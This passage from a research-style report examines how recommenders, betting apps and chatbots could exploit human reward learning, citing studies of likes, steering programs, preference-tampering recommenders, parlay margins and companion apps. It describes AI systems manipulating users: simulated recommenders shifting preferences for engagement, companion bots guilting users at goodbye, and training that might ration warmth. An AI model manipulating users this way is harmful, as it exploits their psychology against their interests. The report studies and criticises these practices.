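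- They may be costly, like a discount voucher, or a free post that takes the place of a paid advertisement.
- They may satisfy people, who then leave. A dating app is an extreme case, since a very good match can end a subscription.

The last column shows the other limit. With equal learning rates, the user's average estimate is correct under every schedule, and the feed gains nothing from bunching. If the user learned more from disappointments than from good surprises, with the rates swapped to 0.1 and 0.3, the random schedule would leave Q at about 0.08 and bunching would drive the user away. The effect therefore depends on real people learning more from good surprises than from disappointments.

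### How people respond to likes

The best data on this come from people who post on social media rather than those who scroll through it. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. They modelled posting for likes as if it were an animal pressing a lever for food. In their model, posting takes effort, but waiting means missing likes the person could be collecting. The faster likes have been coming in, the more the person misses by waiting, so people whose posts are doing well should post again sooner.

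On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter when a person's estimated rate of likes was high. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8% to 18%. The learning model fitted about 70% of the Instagram users better than a model in which likes made no difference. In a later experiment, 176 people posted memes on a mock platform for 25 minutes. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, and people waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes. So likes do affect how fast people post, though the effect is modest.

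The study by Lindström and colleagues shows that people respond to the average rate of reward, as they also do when they work harder for better pay. It did not test whether unpredictable likes hold people better than predictable ones, because the number of likes varied over a range of ten in both halves of the experiment and so was equally hard to predict throughout. The study therefore only partly supports the popular idea, which Lindström and colleagues think it supports, of social media as a Skinner box, the chamber in which Skinner's animals worked for food.

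Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, tested whether people learn at different rates from good and bad surprises. They fitted seven models to the posts of 2,696 Twitter users, split into exploratory and confirmatory samples. The best models, which did better than the 2021 model, combined reward learning with habit, a tendency to keep posting at one's usual pace whatever the response. A version with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises did best in the exploratory sample, but a version with a single rate did best in the confirmatory one. They conclude that there is little evidence of a general bias towards good surprises.

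That counts strongly against the model with rates of 0.3 and 0.1, at least as a description of the average user, though it may describe heavy users better. People who posted more often reacted less when a post got fewer likes than expected, which is the kind of asymmetry the model assumes. The relationship was weak, with a correlation of about 0.07, and the direction of cause is unclear. People who are less bothered by disappointments may post more, or frequent posting may dull the disappointment.

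Frequent posters also relied more on habit. If the same is true of scrolling, which neither study examined, habit could keep a feed's heaviest users scrolling through long stretches of poor items even if they did not misperceive chance. A long-run optimiser might then learn to save its scarce good items for people who are still deciding whether to stay.

### Programs that steered real people

A laboratory game provides the closest thing to a demonstration that an optimiser can discover intermittent reward. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, asked people to choose repeatedly between two squares on a screen and paid them one cent for every smiley face they found. Before each choice, a program determined whether each square would pay. Its goal was to make people choose one particular square, the target. It could not reward the target every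 time because it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game.

The researchers first trained a neural network to predict the choices of 484 people who had played without any such opponent. They then used this network as a simulated user to train the steering program by reinforcement learning, rewarding the program each time the simulated user chose the target. When 157 new people played against the program, they chose the target 70% of the time, even though both squares had the same number of rewards.

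The researchers worked out the program's tactics from further simulations. At the start, it rewarded the target several times in a row. Once the simulated player had settled on the target, the program rewarded it only some of the time. This saved rewards for later and hardly changed the player's choices. The program used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to pick that square. When a player moved away from the target, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once and then go back, so the program placed a reward on that square immediately after each try, when they were about to return to the target.

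The switch to intermittent reward emerged because rewards were scarce, not because anyone had programmed it. Scarcity is one of the conditions under which bunching rewards can be effective. The researchers also simulated the user with networks of only three to ten units. A company with detailed records of millions of people could build a much better simulation.

The simulated user's accuracy matters, though, because a program that is good at exploiting one kind of learner can be nearly useless against another. The steering program got the simulated user to pick the target option 76% of the time, and real people 70% of the time. A program trained against a textbook learning algorithm instead managed only 58% on the human-like network.

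Two further experiments show that the method works on other tasks. In one, people had to press a key for a common shape and hold back for a rare one. The program could change only the order of the shapes and could not see how anyone responded, yet people made 11.7 errors on average instead of 9.5. This is relevant to feeds, which often have a fixed stock of good items and control only when each one appears.

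The other was a ten-round game of trust. In each round, a person received 20 units and could send any number of them to a partner. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the partner chose how much to return. One program played the partner and was trained to maximise its own earnings. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. A second program, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, learned to repay more and ended with a smaller gap in earnings. The researchers trained both programs with reinforcement learning, so a company can keep that method and change the behaviour by changing the objective.

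The evidence applies only partly to products. In the game with two squares, the program controlled both options, and much of its success came from hiding the rewards of the square it was steering people away from. A feed can hide the rewards of one of its own creators or categories, but it can't make a book or a rival app worse. The researchers also gave the program the explicit goal of steering people, whereas a feed with an engagement objective would have to learn that steering increases engagement.

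An international contest, announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, used the same task. Researchers submitted reward schedules for 100 choices, again with 25 rewards on each side, and the organisers tested them on 3,521 people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that its algorithm did best, with 69.8% of choices going to the target. The trained program of 2020 achieved almost exactly the same result, but people designed the tactics in the winning algorithm.

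Shani-Narkiss and colleagues suspected that people like regularity for its own sake, so their algorithm rewarded the target in a pattern that players could follow, unlike a slot machine's. The intervals between rewards grew longer for as long as the player stayed with the target. If the player tried the other side, the pattern stopped, and it began again only when the player had recommitted to the target. Staying with the target reduced players' rewards. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 on average, and the rest found 24.6.

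This result fits the third row of the table, in which a regular schedule holds the user at least as well as a random one. Anyone who looks for exploitation by looking for randomness may therefore miss orderly schedules that still hold people. However, the contest compared whole algorithms, and this one also hid rewards on the other side, so the regular pattern may not be the only reason it worked.

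Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), who organised the contest, conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that quantitative models of choice shaped behaviour more successfully than qualitative psychological principles. However, the algorithm that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues rank first grew out of qualitative principles. The contest had separate tracks for fixed schedules and for schedules that responded to the player, which may explain the disagreement. A company could reach a similar result by optimising or by having a clever designer, so a rule that covers only one of these would be easy to get around.

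### Simulated feeds that learned to change their users

In the game with two squares, the program earned its reward as soon as a person chose the target. A feed that manipulates its users may have to give something up first and benefit only much later, as the earnings-maximising program did when it made generous early repayments in the trust game. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) tested whether a recommender could learn to do this in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They define user tampering as a recommender influencing people's preferences or opinions through its suggestions to increase their long-term engagement.

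Their recommender made 30 suggestions to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. The researchers also built in a simple form of polarisation, based on studies of real social media users, in which seeing articles from the opposing side made simulated users more likely to click on articles from their own.

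Showing a right-wing article to the strong left user loses 0.3 of a click on average. But if 20 suggestions remain, the recommender gains clicks overall as long as the article raises the chance of a click on each of them by more than 1.5 percentage points. The recommender learned this strategy by itself using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. It used roughly the first quarter of the session to work out which side the user was on, then showed mostly articles from the opposing side, which few users clicked on. In the second half, it showed the now more partisan user the articles they wanted. It used the same strategy for left-wing and right-wing users, with the sides reversed, and left the centrist alone because nothing it did could change that user.

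Tampering brought the recommender surprisingly little benefit. A crude alternative, which made random suggestions for the first third of the session and then stuck to the source with the most clicks, earned about as much. Yet the recommender learned to tamper every time the researchers retrained it. This suggests that a company could often give up such a strategy and lose little. It also means that a system with low profits may still have learned one.

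The simulation shows that a recommender can learn to influence users' preferences for long-run gain if such influence is possible. It can't show that this happens in real life, because the researchers built the effect into their set-up, which they describe as highly abstracted. Their definition of exploiting tampering is still useful beyond politics. A recommender exploits tampering if its suggestion differs from the one it would have learned to make if suggestions had no effect on preferences. A learned intermittent schedule could be defined in the same way, by asking whether the recommender would have learned to order items differently if the timing of good items had no effect on later use.

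In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared next-click and long-run training on simulated users whose preferences could drift. Users with certain preferences chose more consistently, which made them easier to please. The long-run recommender pushed most users towards such preferences, and the next-click recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. Next-click training therefore removes the incentive to plan such a shift but does not fully prevent it.

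The researchers scored each recommender in three ways: by the preferences users had at the time, by the preferences they started with, and by the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. They also trained a long-run recommender whose objective included all three scores.

| Score | Next-click | Long-run | Long-run, trained on all three scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By users' current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
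| By their starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By their preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

On engagement, the usual measure (top row), the long-run recommender scored 31% higher than the next-click one. Judged by the preferences users started with, its choices had slightly negative value. A company that measured only engagement would have considered it a clear success. The safer recommender did far better on the lower rows, but its engagement was 30% below that of the unrestricted one. The paper calls this loss slight, but few companies would agree. As in the political simulation, the researchers chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, so the percentages are no guide to what a real company would gain or lose.

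*Balancing Benefits and Risks* (Bolis, Livella and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study of what it calls addiction-aware recommenders, adds habit and overuse to these simulations. Its simulated users combine a habit system, which repeats whatever has been rewarding, with a planning system, which can foresee the after-effects of too much use. The recommender tries four kinds of content and learns which one the user accepts most readily. It finds the most rewarding kind and so draws users towards overuse. Users who rely more on planning resist better, while those who cannot see that a healthier state is available do much worse.

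This recommender learned from users' immediate responses and did not need to withhold anything or plan ahead. The harm came from content that was rewarding at first but left users worse off later. This problem differs from intermittent reward, so making the rewards more regular would not solve it. The paper also calls any simulated user who fails to follow the best possible strategy "addicted", a definition so broad that it would cover most people much of the time. Bolis and colleagues argue for recommenders that promote balanced use, but they did not simulate one, so the study does not estimate how much such a design would help.

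### Has a deployed feed learned an intermittent schedule?

Nobody appears to have shown that a deployed feed has learned an intermittent schedule. The studies of likes used real platforms but did not examine how those platforms ranked content. The steering programs worked on real people, but only in a small game, and the recommenders that learned long-run strategies had only simulated users. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". The newer studies of posting, the contest and the addiction simulations do not measure it either.

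The conditions for learning this strategy do exist. The same 2022 paper describes growing use of reinforcement learning in recommenders, with notable work by YouTube and Meta and significant gains in real-world performance. Companies also have far more user data than the laboratory game required, which was data from 484 players. Some feeds may therefore have learned a version of the strategy.

There are also good reasons to doubt that a video recommender would learn to withhold good items. A large platform has so many videos a given user would enjoy that it has less need to ration them, and users can leave for a competitor after a few bad ones. The long-run benefit of withholding one good video is tiny, appears weeks later and is hard to separate from everything else that affects whether someone opens the app. The evidence for the unequal learning rates that would make bunching worthwhile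 is also weak. A learned schedule seems more likely in products that hand out something scarce or expensive, such as discounts, free credits or dating app matches, than in an ordinary video feed.

Users often report that a feed shows them one item they love among many they don't. A system trained only to get the next click would produce the same experience if its predictions were mediocre, so these reports are not evidence that a feed has learned a reward schedule. Telling the two apart would require training the same feed on the same data with and without the long-run part of its objective, then checking whether the long-run version holds back items that both versions predict the user will like. This test requires the company's models and logs, so for now only the companies can run it.

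## When the recommended item is itself a longshot: betting apps and similar products

The items a betting app recommends are already gambles, so it doesn't need to hold good items back. The company often keeps the largest share of the stake on the bets with the biggest prizes. A ranking model that only maximises revenue from the next bet could therefore profit from longshot preference, without the long-run objective that a video feed would need.

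### How combining bets multiplies the margin

A parlay, which British bettors call an accumulator, joins several bets, or legs, into one and pays only if every leg wins.

Decimal odds give the amount a winner gets back for each dollar staked, including the stake. A typical American sports bet risks $110 to win $100, which is decimal odds of 1.91. If the chance of winning is one half, the average return per dollar staked is 1.91 × 0.5 = 0.955, a loss of 4.5%. A bettor has to win 52.4% of such bets to break even, according to *US Taxation of Gambling Winnings and Incentives to Bet*, which uses the same example.

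Now suppose someone combines four of these bets on four unrelated games. The odds multiply to about 13.31, and the chance of winning all four is 1 in 16:

1.91⁴ × 1/16 ≈ 0.832

The average loss is now 16.8%, although the bookmaker has not worsened the odds on any leg. Each extra leg takes another 4.5% of what would have been left.

| Legs | Chance of winning | Payout on a $10 bet | Average loss |
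| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | $19.10 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | $36.48 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | $133.09 | 16.8% |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | $1,771 | 30.8% |

This calculation fails when the legs come from the same game, because they affect each other. Suppose a team has an even chance of winning and its striker has an even chance of scoring. Goals help teams win, so both might happen one time in three instead of one in four. If the bookmaker multiplied the odds, it would pay 3.65 on a 1 in 3 chance and lose money. Bookmakers therefore price these same-game parlays, also called bet builders, with their own models. At a price of 2.60, the bettor would lose about 13% of the stake on average, but could only work that out by knowing that the chance of both happening was 1 in 3.

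### What operators keep

Two American states publish figures that separate parlays from other sports bets. The table uses the New Jersey Division of Gaming Enforcement's *DGE Announces December 2025 Gaming Revenue Results* (2026) and the Illinois Commission on Government Forecasting and Accountability's *2025 Wagering in Illinois* (2025). The share kept is the part of the stakes left after payouts, before taxes and costs.

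| State and period | Kept on parlays | Kept on all other bets | Parlays' share of stakes | Parlays' share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Jersey, 2025 | 19.2% | 4.9% | 32% | 65% |
| Illinois, year to June 2025 | 17.0% | 5.1% | 30% | 59% |

Parlays account for less than a third of the money staked but most of the revenue. Luck affects these percentages, especially over short periods, but it cannot explain a gap this large when bettors stake billions of dollars on parlays in each state. The pattern continued into January 2026, when New Jersey operators kept 21% of parlay stakes, according to the trade news site InGame.

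Multiplication across legs could alone produce most of the gap. Four legs with a 4.9% margin each would give a combined margin of 18.2%, close to the New Jersey figure. But some bet builders also carry a higher margin. SBC News (2024) published a comparison of British bookmakers' prices on ten bet builders for each of five Premier League matches. The pricing company Propus estimated the true probability of each bet with its own algorithm, then multiplied it by the bookmaker's odds to get the return to player, the share of stakes paid back on average. Margins varied from bet to bet even at the same bookmaker, and were generally higher when the bet included markets on individual players. The result depends on Propus's model being right, but it suggests that bettors can't assume every bet builder has the same margin.

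Suppliers openly promote the margin to bookmakers. Sportradar, which sells sports data and betting software, advertises its bet-building service as a source of "margin growth". Sheelan (2026), in *BetBuilder by Oddin.gg*, puts margins on Oddin.gg's combination bets on video games at up to three times those on standard bets. These are marketing claims, and "up to" could describe a single good month, but the official figures also show higher margins on combinations.

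### Why a revenue ranker would promote the combination

Consider a model that ranks bets by expected revenue:

expected revenue = chance that the user places the bet × stake × share kept

Suppose a user would stake $10 on either bet, with a 10% chance of accepting the single at 1.91 and a 6% chance of accepting the four-leg parlay. Showing the single earns the company 4.5 cents on average (0.10 × $10 × 0.045), while showing the parlay earns about 10 cents (0.06 × $10 × 0.168). The model ranks the parlay first even though the user is less likely to want it. The single would rank first only if the user were almost four times as likely to accept it as the parlay.

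Nothing in this calculation represents the user's psychology. If people overvalue longshots, that appears in the records as a higher acceptance rate, and the model uses it like any other number. The formula fitted to Tversky and Kahneman's students gives an idea of how large the effect could be. It values the parlay's 1 in 16 chance of $133.09 at about $15, and the single's even chance of $19.10 at about $7. A person who followed it would turn down the single for $10 and gladly pay $10 for the parlay, which is the worse deal. (This leaves out the extra pain of losing the stake, so real people would be less keen on both.)

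In Illinois, however, people staked much less on parlays, an average of $19.51 compared with $67.82 on other bets. Operators therefore earned almost the same amount from each, about $3.33 per parlay and $3.48 per other bet. A model that ranked by revenue per bet would be unlikely to promote parlays to everyone. With personalised ranking, it would identify the users who stake nearly as much on a parlay as on a single, or who add parlays to their usual bets, and promote parlays to them.

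Measuring revenue over a longer period could also weaken the incentive to recommend parlays. Someone who keeps betting the same money loses half of it, on average, after about 15 rounds of singles but only about four rounds of parlays. After ten four-leg parlays, more than half of bettors will not have won once. Some of them will leave, so a model trained on revenue over several months might learn to mix in bets that win more often.

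Revenue is also very unevenly distributed. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* found that among online gamblers in Britain, the top 1% of customers provided 37.4% of operators' revenue and the top 10% provided 79%. On average, a customer in the top 1% therefore brought in about 59 times as much revenue as a customer outside it. A model rewarded for total revenue gains as much from a 1% rise in spending by this group as from a 0.6% rise by everyone else. Each customer in the group had staked more than £70,000 in a year, and according to the study, their risk of harm is substantially higher than average.

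Bonuses raise the same problem. Suppose a company can give a $10 free bet to one of two customers. One bets every weekend and will lose $20 whether or not they get it. The other hasn't opened the app for a month, but would return and lose $60 if given the free bet. A model trained to maximise extra revenue would choose the second customer. That person may have been on holiday or trying to quit, and the betting records could look the same in both cases.

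### What companies have disclosed and what critics infer

FanDuel, one of the largest American bookmakers, has a chatbot called AceAI in its app. According to the Daily Racing Form, it answers questions about players' statistics and can assemble a parlay from a user's description. A FanDuel vice president said the aim was to give customers data for "educated decisions". Hello Rookie's *FanDuel’s AceAI Betting Assistant Hits 158,000 Queries With Soccer Coverage Added* reports that the assistant had handled 158,000 queries by June 2026. People placed 232 million parlays online in Illinois alone in the year to June 2025, so the assistant can't yet account for much of the trade in parlays.

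Other assistants have different incentives. *Sports Betting Goes Agentic* describes Monster, which costs $77 a month and tailors its analysis to the user's past bets, and Rithmm, which starts at $30 a month and lets users build their own prediction models. A company that relies on subscriptions has a reason to keep people betting, but it does not earn more when they choose a bet with a worse return. FanDuel does, because it takes the bets itself. An assessor who looked only at the chat window might miss this difference.

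"Personalised" also has two meanings. Sportradar uses the word for bets that customers put together themselves. Some bookmakers have let people request such bets on Twitter, and a bettor who invents a combination may feel some control over the result, as Langer's office workers did with lottery tickets they had picked. Critics use "personalised" to mean that the company profiles the customer. In ConsumerAffairs' *Lawmakers push for federal sports betting safeguards*, supporters of regulation object to real-time tracking and to personalised promotions aimed at vulnerable users, especially young people.

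Some evidence suggests that bookmakers treat customers differently according to how profitable they are. *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences* reports interviews with Australian gamblers, some of whom were seeking treatment. Seven of those not in treatment now used only a betting exchange, where customers bet against each other, because other operators had banned them after they won. These are the gamblers' own accounts, and a bookmaker can identify winning customers without machine learning. But a company that can identify customers who are likely to win can use the same records to find those who are likely to lose.

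The further claim that a ranking model has learned to steer people towards parlays because they lose more on them is still an inference. Heavy promotion doesn't prove it, because people were promoting parlays long before these models existed. Williams (2026), in *From Single-Leg Bets to Parlays*, recalls that Las Vegas casinos printed parlays in Day-Glo colours in the mid-2000s to catch customers' attention. The review *Emergent gambling advertising* found that British television advertisements during football matches showed complex bets more often than simple ones. To find out whether a ranking model had added to this promotion, an investigator would need the model's training objective and a comparison of its menu with the one staff would have chosen.

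### Do bettors know what they are buying?

A parlay might just be entertainment. Waterhouse VC's *How opinion wins out over mathematical probabilities in driving wagering behaviour* (2025) compares same-game parlays to buying bitcoin at $300, because both offer a large possible payout for a small stake and a story to share with friends. On this view, someone who pays $10 for a parlay worth $8.32 has spent $1.68 on an afternoon of suspense, which is cheaper than a cinema ticket. Waterhouse VC is an investor writing about the betting industry, but its argument is reasonable, and the small average stake in Illinois fits it.

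The Australian interviews support this view for some gamblers. One man, who was not in treatment, researched his single bets and then added a few parlays at a dollar or less per leg. He knew the parlays had increased his spending, but it was still modest. Parlays were also the most popular new type of bet among people seeking treatment. They found parlays especially attractive because a win from a small stake might pay for bigger bets, so the cost to them included this further gambling as well as the ticket.

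Bettors can work out the margin on a simple bet with two outcomes. With both sides at 1.91, they add 1/1.91 twice to get 1.047, and 1 divided by 1.047 gives the return of 0.955. The same method works for a four-leg parlay only if the bettor has the prices of all 16 combinations of results. Few people would do that sum, and they can't if the bet builder quotes only the combination they asked for. Bookmakers also don't routinely share data on how people bet, so researchers have little data to work with.

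The odds test could settle much of this. A bookmaker could print "this bet returns 83 cents per dollar on average" next to the price for a random half of its customers and see whether they buy fewer parlays than the other half. If they didn't, that would support the entertainment view without proving it.

### Prediction markets, trading apps and viral posts

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, often $1, if an event happens. The price works like a probability, so a contract at 5 cents is a longshot. The exchange matches buyers with sellers and earns fees, so unlike a bookmaker, it doesn't profit directly when customers lose. Competition between sellers should also keep margins down, but combining contracts compounds any remaining margin. If an even chance costs 51 cents, the buyer gets back 98 cents per dollar on average. Four such contracts, combined at the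 product of their prices, return only 92 cents.

Bookmakers are now bringing combinations to these markets. FanDuel, DraftKings, Fanatics and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase all moved into prediction markets in December 2025, Front Office Sports reported. FanDuel's James Cooper told InGame that its app, FanDuel Predicts, would add more "combos" on everyday sports events and that they should be popular. With a flat fee per contract, a ranker rewarded for fees would favour longshots. At 1 cent per contract, $10 spent at 50 cents buys 20 contracts and costs 20 cents in fees, while $10 spent at 5 cents buys 200 contracts and costs $2. Charging a percentage of the stake would remove this reason to favour longshots.

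Trading apps can have the same incentive when they sell options, which give the buyer the right to trade a share at a set price. An option that pays only if the share price jumps is cheap and usually expires worthless. If an app earns 50 cents per contract, it would earn 50 cents from a customer who buys one $100 contract, but $10 from a customer who spends the same $100 on twenty $5 contracts. An app paid by monthly subscription would not have this reason to recommend cheap options. Share trading fits the pattern poorly, since a diversified portfolio is not a longshot and has a positive expected return.

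Posting on social media also resembles a longshot, though more loosely. Suppose a platform has a million views to distribute among 1,000 new posts. It could give each post 1,000 views, or give ten of them 90,100 each and the other 990 just 100 each. The average is 1,000 views either way. But under the second scheme, a creator who treats the 1% chance of a hit as 5% would expect about 4,600 views, and might post more. The platform would get the extra material at no cost.

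This may not work for long, because creators learn from experience, and after 50 posts about 60% of them would not have had a single hit. But the feed constantly shows them other people's hits, which may keep them thinking about the prize. Uneven views also have an innocent cause, since some posts are much better than others. The comparison would become a serious concern if a platform boosted creators whenever they were about to stop posting, because audience size would then depend on the creator's predicted response rather than on the post. So far this argument rests on incentives and has much less evidence behind it than the betting figures do.

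### Bills on AI targeting of gamblers

The main federal proposal in the United States is the SAFE Bet Act, which would set minimum standards for sports betting. According to the *SAFE Bet fact sheet* (2025) from the office of Rep. Paul Tonko, its House sponsor, the bill would ban operators from using AI to track a player's gambling habits and offer individualised promotions, or to create gambling products such as microbets, which are bets on small events within a game. The bill would also ban some bonuses and odds boosts whether or not AI is involved.

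The SAFE Bet Act is not law. An earlier version failed in the last Congress after the industry and state representatives opposed it, according to Vixio's *SAFE Bet Act Influences State Legislation*. Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the current Senate version, U.S. Congress' *SAFE Bet Act* (2025), on 13 March 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. It will also lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

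State bills have done no better. *Sports Betting And Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a tracker, lists similar bans in Illinois and Oklahoma as stalled and several New York bills as pending. One of the New York bills, Assembly Bill 8916, would stop operators from using AI to track individual bettors and personalise recommendations and promotions, according to State Affairs' *Concerns over addiction lead to states introducing bills to regulate sports betting* (2026). State senator Kristen Gonzalez, a sponsor of another, says her bill would regulate particular uses and still allow messages to people who show signs of problem gambling. That exception is sensible, because a complete ban on tracking would also prevent companies from noticing customers in trouble. A narrower federal bill, the GAME Act of 2026, would ban targeted sports gambling advertisements to under-18s, with penalties of up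 to $100,000 per advertisement for repeat offenders, according to *Algorithmic Gambling Ads The Target Of New Federal Bill*.

The bans on individual targeting do not cover a model that learns from total sales that parlays earn the most and puts them at the top of everyone's screen without tracking individuals. It is also unclear whether an assistant that assembles a parlay on request has "created" a gambling product. Prediction markets may not be covered either, since the SAFE Bet Act is about betting that states authorise. Illinois sent cease-and-desist letters to Kalshi, Robinhood and Crypto.com in 2025 and to Polymarket in January 2026, but Hello Rookie's *Illinois Sports Betting Revenue Is Down 15%* reports that the companies continue to operate through federal channels.

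A tax can change which recommendations score best under a revenue objective, even if the tax law does not refer to AI. Since July 2025, Illinois has charged each operator 25 cents per online bet for its first 20 million bets a year and 50 cents after that. If a company keeps an average of 85 cents from a $5 parlay, the higher rate takes more than half of that. In September 2025, people in Illinois placed 15.2% fewer mobile bets than a year earlier but staked more money overall, according to InGame. InGame also reported that by January 2026 the average parlay at DraftKings had grown by 56% to $28.35. The total staked on parlays had risen by 10.3% at DraftKings but fallen by 20.6% at FanDuel. The tax seems to have discouraged small bets more than longshots. Some of the missing bets may also have moved to prediction markets, which do not pay the tax.

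## How conversational agents could come to reward users unpredictably

Longshot preference gives a chatbot's maker little to exploit, because a chatbot, unlike a betting app, doesn't sell chances at a jackpot, and many people use one for free or for a flat monthly fee. But a chatbot can still give smaller rewards unpredictably, such as a useful answer, a good joke or, from a companion chatbot (one offered as a friend, partner or confidant), affection. Several researchers have compared this unpredictability to a slot machine's, and an early draft of California's companion chatbot law would have required operators to take steps against such rewards.

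The comparison combines four separate mechanisms. A model generates its answers partly at random, and it is better at some tasks than at others. Designers add surprises, such as unprompted messages and locked pictures. A system might also learn to withhold warmth or praise some of the time because this brings people back. This last mechanism is the most worrying, because nobody would have to design it and it could adapt to each user, but it also has the least evidence behind it.

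### Random answers and uneven ability

A language model writes a reply one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it gives every candidate i a score zᵢ, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one candidate at random:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The developer chooses the temperature, T. Suppose the model is choosing between only two words, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1. Lowering T to 0.5 changes these to 94% and 6%, while raising it to 2 changes them to 67% and 33%. Each word drawn affects all the later ones, so the same question can get a good answer on one attempt and a poor one on the next.

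A "try again" button therefore puts the user on a variable-ratio schedule, just as paying for another attempt does with an image generator.

Shen and Yoon compared chatbots with gambling in *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces*, presented in 2025 at CHI, the main conference on how people use computers. They examined the interfaces of eight chatbots and identified four features that might encourage addiction: varying answers, text that appears word by word, notifications, and empathetic, agreeable replies. They argued that varying answers make the reward uncertain, which tends to increase dopamine release, as slot machines do. They based this argument on neuroscience and did not measure dopamine in chatbot users.

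Answers can also vary without the reward varying, which the argument overlooks. For example, two differently worded pancake recipes that both work are worth the same to the cook. With most tasks, the user is done after the first good answer, whereas a slot machine player can bet the winnings again. Roleplay is more like a slot machine because no reply completes the task.

Uneven ability can look like random answers from the outside. A model that answers half of all questions well might have a 50% chance on every question, or it might always succeed on half of them and always fail on the rest. The user's hit rate over a week is the same, but trying again helps only in the former case. If R is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, the variance splits into two parts:

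Var(R) = E[Var(R | task)] + Var(E[R | task])

The left-hand part comes from random draws and the right-hand part from differences between tasks. If the model has a 50% chance of success on every task, all of the 0.25 variance comes from the draws. If it has a 90% chance on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the others, the draws contribute 0.09 and the differences between tasks 0.16. A developer can lower the temperature to shrink the part due to draws, but needs a better model to shrink the rest.

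Unpredictable replies are not exploitative in themselves. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a taxonomy of 37 manipulative designs, suggests that a company could make its chatbot less predictable by making its replies more random. The paper gives no example of a company doing so. It would be a clumsy way to keep users, because a high enough temperature (the setting that controls randomness) also makes the answers worse.

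### Surprises that designers add

Designers create some uncertainty deliberately. Joshi and colleagues describe the companion app Replika sending a user blurred "romantic selfies", which turned out to require a paid upgrade. They also show ChatGPT ending a reply with an offer to reveal something if the user asks. Replika's rewards for logging in every day for a week instead follow a fixed schedule, because the user knows exactly when the reward is due, though they may still be hard to give up.

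Unprompted messages are harder to classify. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. While visiting her boyfriend, one woman received messages asking where she was. Another suspected that her companion's occasional messages were partly the platform nudging her to chat, but also felt that he needed her company. Like other phone messages, these resemble an interval schedule, but they also prompt the user to come back.

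The best measurements are of how companion apps reply when users say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges before the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers sorted the replies by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic, such as guilt, a hint that the user would miss something, or a description of physically holding the user back.

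The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none, and including it would lower the average to 31%. No real users took part in the audit, although the paper calls these "real farewells". Several of the apps host enormous numbers of characters, many written by users, so some of the clinginess may come from how a character was written rather than from the company's training.

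To test the tactics, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages, average | Further seconds, average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
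| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| Claiming to need the user | 0.93 | 42 |

The hint increased use by far the most because it made people curious. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing and found that about 75% of those people had repeated that they were leaving.

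A hint of something withheld resembles, on a small scale, what the withholding test looks for, but one teaser is not a reward schedule. De Freitas and colleagues separate these tactics from "reward loops". The apps also used them after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long history with the user. In a later experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app, and needy and coercive language had some of the strongest effects. A company that trained its agent to prolong sessions might keep the clingy replies, while one that trained it to retain users for a month might drop them and keep the teasers.

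### How training could teach an agent to ration warmth

A company that trains on user ratings releases a model, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on individual replies, adjusts the model to make replies like the popular ones more probable, then releases the new version and repeats the process. If people like praise, the model learns to praise more. This process doesn't favour cool replies, because they get worse ratings and the model receives no credit for making the next warm reply more welcome.

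Training can favour rationing warm replies only if people rate a reply against what they expected and training credits each reply with later ratings. Suppose a reply is either warm (1) or cool (0). The user starts out expecting 0, and after each reply their expectation moves halfway towards that reply's value. They click thumbs-up whenever a reply beats their expectation by at least 0.3.

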